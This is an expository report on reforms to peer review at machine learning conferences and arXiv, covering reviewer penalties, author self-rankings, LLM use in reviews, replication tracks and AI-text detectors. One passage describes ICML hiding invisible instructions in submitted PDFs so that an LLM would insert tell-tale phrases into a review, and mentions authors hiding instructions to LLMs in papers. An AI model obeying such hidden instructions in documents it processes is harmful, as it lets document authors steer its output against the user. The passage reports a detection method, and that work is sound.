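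The 20-paper limit will affect very few people. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The other limit will have more effect, and ICLR concedes that it may hurt established researchers from other fields and students with several good papers that were rejected through bad luck. It also gives newcomers a reason to list a qualified referee as an author who contributed nothing to the paper.

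Kim and colleagues want to reward referees as well as punish them. In their scheme, authors would first see only the summary, strengths and questions in each report, and rate how well the referee had understood the paper. They would see the criticisms and scores only after rating, so they couldn't take revenge for a low score. Good referees would earn badges to display on their academic profiles. However, a referee could summarise a paper well and then dismiss it carelessly, and the ratings wouldn't reflect that.

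### Early summaries and authors' own rankings

In 2026 NeurIPS also changed the discussion by requiring each area chair to post an initial summary of the reports before authors wrote their replies. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes three kinds of summary: the paper is heading for acceptance, it is heading for rejection unless the referees have badly misread it, or the decision depends on a list of specific concerns. In the third case, authors could ignore any concern that wasn't on the list.

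The summaries could deal with a problem that the 2025 chairs had noticed, because a short list of concerns leaves less to argue about. Some referees had raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. The summaries also give area chairs more influence early in the process, and an area chair who has told the authors in writing that a paper has no chance of acceptance may be reluctant to change course. The organisers extended the 2025 penalties to area chairs, who could lose access to the reports on their own papers if their summaries were late.

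ICML tried another source of information by letting authors with several submissions rank them from best to worst. A formula then adjusted the referees' scores as little as possible to match that order. In Su and Su's example, an author's four papers scored 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranked the one that scored 4 above the one that scored 7. The closest scores that match the ranking are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. ICML sorted papers by the size of the change and told area chairs which ones had a large change, but not whether the score had gone up or down, so that they could check the reports or find another referee. It did not use the adjusted scores to make decisions.

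In a 2023 trial, 1,342 authors ranked their own ICML submissions, 2,592 papers in total. Su and Su report that the papers authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were their authors' top choice. The rankings predicted citations better than the referees' scores did.

Authors know things about their work that a referee can't learn in a few hours. But they can also affect the outcome by giving more talks about their favourite paper, releasing better code for it and citing it in their next one. The 17 out of 22 is also less striking than it looks, because an author with two papers has to rank one of them first, so a large share of all the papers were somebody's top choice. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors by Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), co-authors who ranked the same pair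 of papers disagreed about a third of the time, and authors' rankings differed from the conference's decisions about as often.

Su and Su also cite a proof that authors do best by ranking honestly. The proof concerns authors who benefit from the adjusted scores, but in 2026 the scores were used only to raise a flag, so the result may not carry over.

Nobody has measured how most of these reforms affect the quality of decisions. NeurIPS called its 2025 pilot successful, but the 11 rejections show only how often the organisers used the penalty. The best evidence comes from ICLR 2025, where a tool used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to comment on referees' drafts. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that offered these comments on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reports. Of the referees who got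 comments, 27% revised their reports, which became about 80 words longer. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised versions more informative. Nobody has shown that better reports make two committees more likely to agree.

### AI-written papers and reports

Referees and authors were already using LLMs heavily when the conferences wrote rules on their use. Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, estimated that referees wrote at least 15.8% of the reports for ICLR 2024 with AI assistance. Borderline papers that received such a report were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classed 21% of the reports for ICLR 2026 as entirely machine-written.

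The papers looked better. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that 9% of the submissions were more than half AI text, and that people wrote 61% mostly or entirely themselves. Detectors make mistakes, and a rough draft polished by a chatbot differs from a report that nobody thought about, so these numbers measure how common the tools are but are a poor measure of harm.

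ICLR allowed LLMs if people disclosed using them. It ran two detectors over all the reviews, told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as wholly machine-written, and left them to judge whether those reviews were any good. It had a more reliable test for papers, because chatbots invent references. Software looked up every reference in every submission, and at least three people checked the ones it couldn't find. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference, which partly explains its high number of desk rejections.

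ICML 2026 gave referees a choice between two policies. One allowed LLMs for understanding the paper and polishing the report, and the other banned them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers checked the second group. They hid an instruction in each PDF that a person wouldn't see but an LLM would read, telling it to put two particular phrases in the report. Software picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a person writing the right pair by accident was less than one in ten billion. (ICML punishes authors who hide instructions to LLMs in their papers, so it was using a trick that it forbids to others.)

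The organisers caught and deleted 795 reports, about 1% of the total, by 506 referees who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of the 506, 398 were refereeing as a condition of their own submissions, and ICML rejected the 497 papers concerned. The 1% is a minimum because the method catches only referees who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole refereeing period. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, one area chair reports losing one of 16 papers this way and recommending only one of the 16 for acceptance, where the conference's average rate would suggest four.

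It is harder to tell whether LLMs change which papers get in. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reports from the three conferences to see whether reports written with LLM help treat papers written with LLM help differently. At first they seemed to. But the same pattern could appear without any bias towards LLM-written text, if weak papers contain more of it and referees who rely on a chatbot are kinder to weak papers in general.

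NeurIPS is running an experiment on the use of LLMs in refereeing. In 2026 it banned referees from using them, except for volunteers reviewing papers whose authors had also agreed. Some volunteers could use an LLM more or less as they liked, and others got structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reports without knowing which were which. This measures what area chairs think of a report, which is easier to find out than whether the report was right.

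Midway through the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that runs the refereeing, and published the names of authors, referees and area chairs for a large number of papers. Reports of threats and collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its value before the authors' replies, stopped the discussion and gave each paper to a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. Papers were then accepted at about the same rate as papers with the same scores in earlier years. This is reassuring about the general standard, but the rates would also have been similar if the new area chairs had simply followed the scores.

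### Do journals decide more consistently?

Few people have tested journals in this way. A journal has no fixed date on which to split its referees into two committees, and an editor would need twice as many referees to have a paper reviewed by two separate sets. Most studies of journals instead measure how well a paper's referees agree with one another.

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of agreement between journal referees and found that they disagree a great deal. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. The kappa for the two NeurIPS committees was about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. These higher figures don't show that conferences are more consistent than journals, because each NeurIPS decision combined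 several referees' opinions, which cancels out some of the differences between individuals.

The closest thing to a repeat decision is an old and much-criticised experiment in psychology. In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 articles from leading journals, invented new names for the authors and their institutions, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or referees recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine.

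These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so if having passed once made no difference, we would expect about seven of the nine papers to be rejected. But the referees could see that the papers came from obscure (invented) institutions, so prejudice may explain some of the rejections, and some of the findings may no longer have seemed new. Nine papers is also a very small sample compared with the 882 at NeurIPS.

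None of these studies measured how much a journal gains by sending the revised paper back to the same referees.

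## Machine learning under deadlines: which work is rewarded

A conference could make consistent decisions and still favour some kinds of work over others. Critics of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR say these conferences favour papers reporting slightly higher scores on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) over theory, long studies, corrections and attempts to repeat other people's experiments. This criticism extends an old complaint about safe, incremental papers.

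### Complaints from 2018 and 2020

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described four bad habits: presenting guesses as explanations, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify, describing systems in words that made them sound more capable than they were, and crediting new methods with gains that came from something else.

That last habit is the easiest to connect with deadlines. Suppose a group adds a component to a neural network, spends a month tuning the new network's settings, and finds that it outperforms an older network that nobody has tuned. The group attributes the improvement to the component. Tuning the older network just as carefully would show whether the component mattered, but it would take another month and could only make the paper look weaker.

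Lipton and Steinhardt blamed complacency, poor incentives and the field's rapid growth, which had left too few experienced referees. They picked their examples by hand, so the paper doesn't show how common the habits were. They also pointed out that Drew McDermott had made a similar complaint in 1976, when he criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after abilities such as understanding. The field's main conference then met only every second year.

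Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticised conference deadlines in a 2020 blog post, *Time to Rethink the Publication Process in Machine Learning*. He wrote that students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in that time. He thought some of the most important advances had come from slower work. He wanted journals that decide quickly to review the papers, and conferences to choose their programmes from what the journals accepted.

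The students' question is direct evidence that a deadline can change which project someone starts, though the account comes from one professor. NeurIPS now does a little of what Bengio proposed by inviting journal papers to its meeting, but in 2026 its main track accepted about 90 times as many papers as the conference invited from journals.

### The 2025 case against the conference model

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tried to quantify the problem and concluded that the big annual conferences were unsustainable. They reported that the publication rate per author had more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. They also argued that research becomes outdated before its authors can present it, and that online discussion of the conferences is mostly negative.

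The figure of 4.5 is a rate per professor. Chen and colleagues counted the AI papers in CSRankings, a public dataset of professors' papers at selective computer science conferences, and divided the total by the number of "effective faculty" in AI. A professor who works in two areas counts as half a person in each.

Counting professors who work in two areas as half a person in each can raise the number of AI papers per faculty member without anyone writing more AI papers. Suppose ten professors publish three AI papers each per year, and four of them also work in another area. Together they have 30 papers, but the effective faculty is 6 + 4 × ½ = 8, so the rate is 3.75. If two more of the ten take up a second area and keep writing three AI papers a year, the effective faculty falls to 7 and the rate rises to 4.3.

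Leaving out students probably matters more. Students and postdocs do much of the work on these papers but don't appear in the denominator, so a professor who doubles the size of a laboratory may double the rate while each student writes as much as before. Papers per first author is a more telling measure, because in machine learning the first author usually does most of the work. Chen and colleagues, who estimated travel to NeurIPS 2024, report 3,836 different first authors for its 4,037 papers, or about 1.05 papers each. The typical lead author therefore had one accepted paper at the year's largest conference, though some will have had others at ICML or ICLR.

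Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how fast research goes stale. They argue from two periods of about seven months: the time between submitting a paper and presenting it, and the time it takes for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete to double. The first figure is correct for NeurIPS 2026, which opened 214 days after its deadline. The doubling time describes how quickly AI systems improve. A paper measuring what one chatbot can do may be out of date after seven months, but a proof won't be. A direct test would count how many of the main results in one year's accepted papers had been beaten or contradicted by the time of the meeting.

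A rejected paper may lose its claim to novelty before it can be resubmitted, because the best score on a benchmark can rise between one conference and the next. NeurIPS's rule about contemporaneous work gives authors some protection, but a group rejected by NeurIPS in September that submits to ICML in January will have to beat much of what came out in between.

This loss falls mainly on papers that claim the best score, the kind conferences supposedly favour. It is a reason to publish faster, which conflicts with the complaint that work is rushed. Chen and colleagues want year-round refereeing partly to solve both problems. It might, since authors could submit when their work was ready, without waiting for the next deadline, but only if decisions came quickly.

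For the claim about mood, they collected 405 threads from the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning and scored them with VADER, a program that rates text by its positive and negative words. More than 71% were negative. Of these, 34.6% used words such as "anxiety", "burnout" or "stress". The abstract gives this as 35% of the discussion, but it is only about 100 of the 405 threads, or a quarter.

VADER suits this material badly because it treats "rejected", "error" and "loss" as negative words. "Rejected" is hard to avoid when discussing a conference, and "loss" is the ordinary machine learning term for the quantity that training reduces. About three-quarters of submissions are rejected, so many people who post after the decisions will be disappointed. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group, such as threads about journals or other topics on the same forum. Their sample shows that distress is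 easy to find, which matters in itself. They also concluded that this distress discourages risky research, but they didn't measure that effect.

They also found that accepted papers at NeurIPS had grown roughly linearly while rejections had grown almost exponentially. This difference mostly reflects the curves they fitted, since NeurIPS's acceptance rate has stayed near a quarter and acceptances and rejections must therefore have grown at similar rates. Acceptances have since stopped following the straight line, rising from 4,037 in 2024 to 7,896 in 2026.

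The rest of the paper is about the travel and crowding that large conferences cause. Flights for the first authors at NeurIPS 2024 produced an estimated 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than the city of Vancouver emits in a day. The venue could hold about 18,000 people, and the organisers ran a lottery for places for people without papers. Chen and colleagues propose regional meetings linked online, with papers refereed separately from the meetings. They think that limiting submissions and holding a conference in several cities don't go far enough, because everyone still submits at once. The regional meetings would cut travel, but only the change to refereeing would affect what kinds of papers people write.

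### The defence of deadlines

The main argument for deadlines is that they get work finished. Like Bengio's complaint, this argument rests mostly on experience. If preprints bunched around the NeurIPS deadline, that would show that authors time their papers to the conference, but not whether another two months would have improved the papers or only delayed them. A conference that moved its deadline would provide a better test, especially if someone compared the errors in its papers before and after the change.

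Data support the argument about speed. In 2026 NeurIPS took little more than a third as long to reach its decisions as the Artificial Intelligence Journal takes to accept a paper. But preprints weaken both this defence and the charge of staleness, because readers don't have to wait for the referees.

ICLR rejected Mamba, a neural network design, in 2024. Chen and colleagues cite the rejection as a sign that conferences put quantity before depth. But Mamba was a new method with strong benchmark results, the sort of paper that critics say gets in too easily. Chance is a simpler explanation, given how often two committees disagree. Other researchers had been building on the preprint since December 2023 and continued to do so after the rejection.

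Anonymous refereeing is supposed to let an unknown student compete with a famous laboratory. The best evidence that it helps is an experiment at a web search conference, reported in *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017). Half of the referees saw the authors' names, and they were more likely than the other half to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at leading companies and universities.

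Anonymity doesn't remove the advantage, however. In *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), David Tran, Alex Valtchanov and colleagues studied ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 and found that decisions favoured prestigious institutions even after controlling for a paper's quality. Preprints can reveal to referees who wrote a paper, but in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (2023), Elazar and colleagues found that posting one before refereeing had at most a small effect on acceptance at ICLR, and no larger effect for well-known authors. Both studies estimated quality indirectly, using measures such as citations, which an institution's fame can also increase.

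### Deadlines, growth, money and jobs

Most of what critics blame on deadlines has other possible causes, and comparing AI with other fields helps to separate them. Chen and colleagues' data include theoretical computer science and computer systems, which also publish at conferences with fixed deadlines. Output per effective professor stayed fairly stable in those fields over the decade in which it doubled in AI, so deadlines alone can't explain the rise.

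The obvious difference is AI's growth. The number of effective faculty in AI nearly doubled over the same period, while the numbers in theory and systems fell between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because people moved into AI. More students, grants and company partners would raise a professor's output under any publishing system.

Growth also limits how much a conference can change its format. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, added a journal-style stage in which authors could revise and resubmit. The conference received 985 submissions, 21.3% more than the year before. NeurIPS received about 22 times as many in 2025, and its schedule had no room even for an extra exchange with authors.

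Company money affects which subjects researchers choose. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed AI papers on arXiv and found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than those from universities, and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Companies and universities submit to the same conferences by the same deadlines, so deadlines can't easily explain the difference.

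More recent figures show how quickly subjects change. Sokolov and Kogan searched the abstracts of 19,152 papers accepted in 2026. The shares of papers on coding agents, memory for agents and GPU kernels (programs that run on AI chips) each more than doubled between ICLR in April and NeurIPS in December. The share on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, fell by about 40%.

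Fashionable subjects account for few of the papers, even if their growth looks like a field chasing fashions. Papers on GPU kernels went from 6 to 22, out of nearly 8,000 at NeurIPS, and papers on AI agents made up only 3.4% of the programme, though a looser definition would probably include more. Fashionable subjects seem to need bigger teams, since 21% of the agent papers at NeurIPS had ten or more authors, compared with 7% of all papers. These counts don't include journals, so we can't tell from them whether conferences follow fashion more closely than journals do.

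Hiring and degree requirements add a separate pressure. If a university requires a paper at a top conference before a doctoral defence, students will plan their work around the conference. Requiring a journal article instead would change where they submit, but would not necessarily make their papers more substantial. Medicine relies on journals, and some of its authors still published large numbers of letters.

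Journals also publish few replications, which are studies that repeat earlier ones to check them. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, estimated that only about 1% of papers in 100 leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications. Conference deadlines can't explain this low rate, because psychologists publish mainly in journals.

### Replications and refutations

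NeurIPS's organisers accept that their field undervalues replication. In *MLRC 2026* (2026), they write that the usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward studies that propose no new design, beat no record and introduce no dataset. Joelle Pineau started MLRC, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, at ICLR 2018. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce its results and reported what they found. Some university courses, including one at the University of Amsterdam, used the challenge as teaching material.

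Since then the organisers have tried to make the work count for more on a CV. They first published the reports in ReScience, a journal for reproducibility studies, and moved to TMLR in 2023. In 2025 they held their own conference at Princeton, and in 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track.

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, about one for every 490 in the main track. In at least two cases, two of them examine the same earlier paper, so the track tested fewer results than you would expect from 16 papers. There may be so few papers because few people attempt replications, because few attempts are good enough, or because most authors didn't think the track was worth the effort of submitting.

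The NeurIPS reproducibility track also offers a smaller reward than its official status implies. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must accept a paper before it is eligible for the track, and the paper does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. An employer who counts NeurIPS papers won't count it. Authors also have to present in Sydney rather than at one of the other two sites.

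To make room for replications, NeurIPS turned to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal with no submission deadlines. This partly supports critics of deadlines. But TMLR also requires less novelty than NeurIPS, and that may matter more than its lack of deadlines. A conference could drop its novelty requirement for one track and keep its deadlines.

In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues argued in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences inevitably accept some wrong papers, and sometimes single them out for praise, but have no respected place to publish corrections. A refutation might reanalyse the original data or find a mistake in a proof, and needn't repeat the experiment.

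There are practical objections to a refutations track. It would give people a reason to go looking for vulnerable papers, and the original authors would need a chance to reply. Referees would have to decide who was right, which is harder than judging one paper and might take longer than a conference allows. NeurIPS didn't create such a track in 2026. The closest equivalents it had were the reproducibility track and a new category for negative results.

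Schaeffer, Kazdan and one of their co-authors, Yegor Denisov-Blanch, won an award in the reproducibility track for *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. It re-examined a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025 on min-p, a method for choosing each word a language model writes. The original paper had left out some of its data from human raters and run statistical tests incorrectly. Min-p also did no better than older methods on benchmarks when all the methods were tuned equally. Lipton and Steinhardt had described this problem with unequal tuning seven years earlier.

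The critique was posted as a preprint in June 2025, about two months after the ICLR meeting, and appeared in the NeurIPS programme 18 months later. Preprints can therefore speed up corrections as well as new results. But a reader who finds the original in ICLR's proceedings may never hear of the critique.

AI may make it much easier to check published results. The reproducibility track's best paper award went to a study that used coding agents to audit the evidence behind NeurIPS 2025 papers. In the summer of 2026, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to point their own agents at that year's ICML papers and publish a log of each attempt, including failures. An automated judge checked the logs. The first 750 participants who asked could get $20 of computing credit, enough for small experiments but far too little to train a large model. Agents would often have to simplify,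 so a reproduction might fail because of the simplification rather than a flaw in the paper. Still, a log takes much less effort than an article, and more people may check results if they don't have to write a paper.

### Contribution types at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has also tried to change how referees judge papers in its main track. To encourage a wider range of work, it announced in April 2026 that authors would have to choose one of five contribution types (NeurIPS, 2026). Nobody could change the type after submission. Referees used the same form for every paper, but NeurIPS gave them different guidance for each type on how to interpret quality, clarity, significance and originality.

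| Type | Guidance to referees | Examples NeurIPS gave |
|---|---|---|
| General | New insight into existing methods counts as original | *Segment Anything*; *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* |
| Theory | Correctness comes first, and experiments aren't necessary | *Neural Tangent Kernel*; *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* |
| Use-Inspired | The need must come from real users, and unusual datasets are welcome | *Estimating Canopy Height at Scale*; a model that imitates a climate simulation |
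| Concept & Feasibility | The idea must be highly original and may be too big to test fully in one paper | Capsule networks; *Stochastic Variational Inference* |
| Negative Results | The finding must be important, surprising and backed by analysis | *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*; *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* |

The theory guidance addresses the charge about benchmarks. It tells referees not to mark a theory paper down for having no experiments, and not to require a new algorithm in such a paper to beat the best existing one. The 2026 handbook similarly tells area chairs that new approaches can't be expected to match the best results at first, and that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't".

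The guidance for unusual papers is less generous. The NeurIPS handbook describes a Concept & Feasibility paper as a high-risk idea "with preliminary results", but the referees' guidelines require strong support for every claim and contrast this with workshop papers, which may present work in progress. An author with an exciting idea and two small experiments could reasonably read the handbook as an invitation to submit and then be rejected under the guidelines.

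Negative results face a similar difficulty. They have to contradict something many people believe, so a failed experiment alone isn't enough. NeurIPS's example of what to reject is a proof that a linear classifier, which separates categories with a straight line or flat surface, can't separate categories with a curved boundary. The proof would be rigorous and important, but everyone already knows the result. By this standard, a study that reran a little-known paper and got a worse score would fail because few people had believed the original. A successful replication would also fail because it confirms what readers expected.

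The shared review form may also lead referees back to the usual standard. Its description of a score of 5, a clear acceptance, includes "good-to-excellent evaluation", and it gives limited evaluation as a typical reason to reject a borderline paper. Referees of a theory paper have to remember that "evaluation" doesn't mean experiments.

NeurIPS's examples suggest that conferences have always been open to such work. Nine of the ten papers in the table appeared at conferences, and the exception, *Stochastic Variational Inference*, appeared in JMLR. The paper on generalization, a negative result, won a best paper award at ICLR in 2017. But a list of well-known successes leaves out rejected and forgotten papers, as well as projects that nobody started.

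Acceptance rates for each type would be a useful first check on whether the guidance works, but they would be hard to interpret. NeurIPS expected most authors to choose General. Those who chose Negative Results may have been unusually confident, or may have chosen it as a fallback after their method failed. The mix of accepted papers could also change because authors relabelled work they would have submitted anyway.

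The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) goes further by considering a paper's type when it assigns referees. It asked referees which types they preferred, and encouraged area chairs to give a specialised paper at least some referees who had chosen its type and knew the subject. This may help, because people who like theory are probably better at judging it than people who have just read a page of instructions. It could also make papers of different types harder to compare, if referees give higher scores to the type they prefer.

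NeurIPS could measure how a paper's label affects its reviews, separately from the paper's content, by sending some submissions to two sets of referees, as it did in its consistency experiments. One set would use the guidance for the type the author chose, and the other would use the General guidance. The organisers already run randomised experiments on refereeing each year.

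## arXiv and the position-paper tracks: limits on surveys and opinion

Between October 2025 and June 2026, arXiv and NeurIPS both restricted surveys and position papers. These papers report no new experiments, so a chatbot can draft one entirely from existing material. When surveys took months to write, fewer were written, and a well-organised one was a fair sign that its author knew the subject. Singh (2025), who interviewed arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg for the research institute Data & Society, wrote that LLMs had made a paper's presentation a much less reliable guide to its substance.

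### arXiv's rule of October 2025

On 31 October 2025 arXiv changed how its moderators treat surveys and position papers in computer science. According to its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), such papers "must now be accepted at a journal or a conference" and pass peer review there before arXiv will consider them. Singh adds that authors have to send proof, and that arXiv will probably reject a submission without it.

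Moderators had previously accepted survey and position papers at their discretion, according to *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, from the library of HKUST, a university in Hong Kong. It quotes arXiv's explanation for the change, that generative AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. All of arXiv's subjects were growing, but computer science had grown most. arXiv described the low-effort papers as "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the technology news site 404 Media.

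Some months earlier, in August 2025, a forum user posting as root (2025) wrote that moderators were considering such a rule, and blamed surveys written to inflate citation counts. The post is anonymous and therefore weak evidence, but it also described a survey that moderators had put on hold even though its authors came from more than 20 universities.

The rule saves moderators a lot of work, because checking an acceptance letter takes a minute, while judging a survey requires reading it and knowing the subject. Acceptance is a rough test of quality, though. *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure* (Nazarovets and Suchikova, 2026), published in a journal about publishing, discusses the rule but dates it to late 2024, a year too early.

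Avasthi (2026), a critic of the rule, wrote that even the strongest champions of open science were "starting to build journals by accident". Surveys and position papers in computer science now reach arXiv after journals, although arXiv was meant to get ahead of them. On the other side, Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes an academic who said that in computer science a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status. That gives people a reason to post thin surveys and arXiv a reason to care about quality, even though its stated mission is to share papers quickly.

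### How many surveys, and how many by machine

The fullest case against machine-written surveys came out in the same month as the rule. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compared them to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. (Theirs is a position paper, so a few weeks later arXiv would have wanted proof of acceptance.)

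A search of arXiv's computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 found 10,063 with words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in their titles. The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022. The method is crude, since it can include a paper about fake product reviews and miss a survey whose title has none of the search words, but these errors are unlikely to have created the trend.

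To find out how much of the growth came from AI-generated text, Lin and colleagues ran the papers through an AI-text detector, then repeated the analysis with two others, DeTeCtive and MAGE. All three gave higher scores after 2022. DeTeCtive's score rose 31% from 2022 to 2023 and 42% the following year, and MAGE's rose 71% and 53%. But their scores had also risen 23% and 16% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Something else, perhaps changes in subject or style, must have caused that earlier rise and probably contributed to the later ones.

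The other tests measured whether surveys were becoming more alike. The overlap between reference lists of surveys on similar topics rose from under 40% before 2022 to over 60% afterwards, while two unrelated surveys shared less than 1%. Abstracts also became more alike, with average similarity scores of 0.60 in 2022, 0.84 in 2023 and 0.80 in 2024. Two authors who gave the same chatbot the same request would produce this pattern, but so would two careful authors writing about a year-old subject with little to cite yet. The samples were small, and Lin and colleagues call the overlap an indicator, not proof.

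They also counted "abnormal" authors, people who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. These became more common every year, although the rise was only slightly faster after 2022. The most persuasive evidence is a single example. More than five surveys of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, appeared in about a month, which is more than anyone needs, whether people or AI wrote them.

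Surveys were still a small part of arXiv. The 10,063 surveys average about 170 a month, and arXiv received 20,569 submissions in total in September 2024. Even if surveys were arriving at twice their average rate by then, they made up less than 2% of the total. This counts only surveys that arXiv posted, so their share of submissions may have been higher. Surveys could still make it harder to find a good introduction to a subject, but blocking them would not reduce arXiv's workload much.

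Lin and colleagues wanted authors to disclose their use of AI, referees to be stricter with surveys, and someone to set up a respected venue for surveys, since conferences rarely accept them. They didn't ask for a ban. Their boldest proposal was to replace one-off surveys with online ones that software would update within hours of a new result and experts would then correct. Authors could cite dated snapshots. Lin and colleagues also conceded that many readers now ask a chatbot for a quick overview. A survey that offers no more than that is redundant even if accurate, because readers can get a newer overview on demand.

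### What arXiv did next

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author; an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked chatbot output. Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, set the standard of proof at "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user, 404 Media reported. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of a chatbot's note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

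Under the third limit, in force since 1 October 2026, nobody in any subject can submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three under consideration at once, the journalist Gault (2026) reports. In arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls this a stopgap. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

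Gault also writes that computer science submissions grew sixfold in those two years. That can hardly be right, because computer science would have had to make up less than a third of arXiv submissions in 2024 and could have made up all of them in 2026. Avasthi reports sixfold growth for the AI category alone, which is more plausible.

arXiv's total is no measure of the 2025 rule, since surveys were such a small part of it. The complaints did change, however. arXiv now objects to "thin papers of narrow scope" and to authors who cut one study into several papers. These are research papers, which the 2025 rule doesn't touch. Some people who would have posted surveys may have switched to small studies, but AI tools had also become much better at running experiments, so the same flood might have come anyway.

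Dietterich defended the cap, saying that a small proportion of authors took up much of the moderators' time and delayed everyone else's papers by days or weeks. Avasthi objected that rejected submissions count toward the cap, and that how much science people can share now depends on how much time volunteers have. A researcher with good AI tools might legitimately finish three papers in a month.

### Position papers at ICML and NeurIPS

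Position papers must be accepted at a refereed venue before they can go on arXiv, and until recently the big machine learning conferences had no track for them. ICML opened one in 2024. Kim and colleagues' proposal to let authors rate their referees appeared there in 2025, and much of the debate about how the conferences work now takes place in position papers.

NeurIPS followed with a pilot position-paper track in 2025. It received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 left after withdrawals and desk rejections (NeurIPS (2025)). That rate, about 8%, was roughly a third of the main track's. The organisers deliberately kept the number low so they could give each author more help with presenting the argument. They acknowledged rejecting papers with high scores, some because the subject was too specialised for a broad discussion.

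The pilot ran late because about 35% of the referees didn't respond and the organisers had to find emergency replacements, as NeurIPS (2026) explained when it announced the track's second year. Some authors missed the deadlines of other conferences while they waited. The organisers had also replaced authors' usual direct replies to referees with a survey, partly to stop authors from bullying referees.

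For 2026, NeurIPS restored the discussion, drew referees from the same pool as the main track and said it would bring acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks. Its call for papers also tightened the definition of a position paper. The title has to state the position, authors must explain why the paper belongs in this track, and literature reviews aren't eligible. Position-paper submissions rose to about 970, roughly 40% more than in 2025. The main track probably grew by about half, so there is little sign that arXiv's rule led many more people to submit opinion pieces to NeurIPS.

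### The detector at NeurIPS 2026

The 2026 call also required papers to be "substantially written by human authors". Authors could use AI in their research, but in the text only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and they had to declare how they had used it. The chairs argued that referees can't tell whether an author checked every line a chatbot wrote, so the referees have to do the checking. They thought this a poor use of referees' time for papers that consist mainly of argument.

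To enforce the rule, the chairs used a detector from Pangram Labs (NeurIPS, 2026). The software divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI text, and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

| Papers | Number tested | Scored 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 11.9% |
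| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 42.7% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 9.3% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% |

Machine-written text grew in both NeurIPS tracks but was far more common in position papers, which would make sense if people use chatbots most for papers that don't need data.

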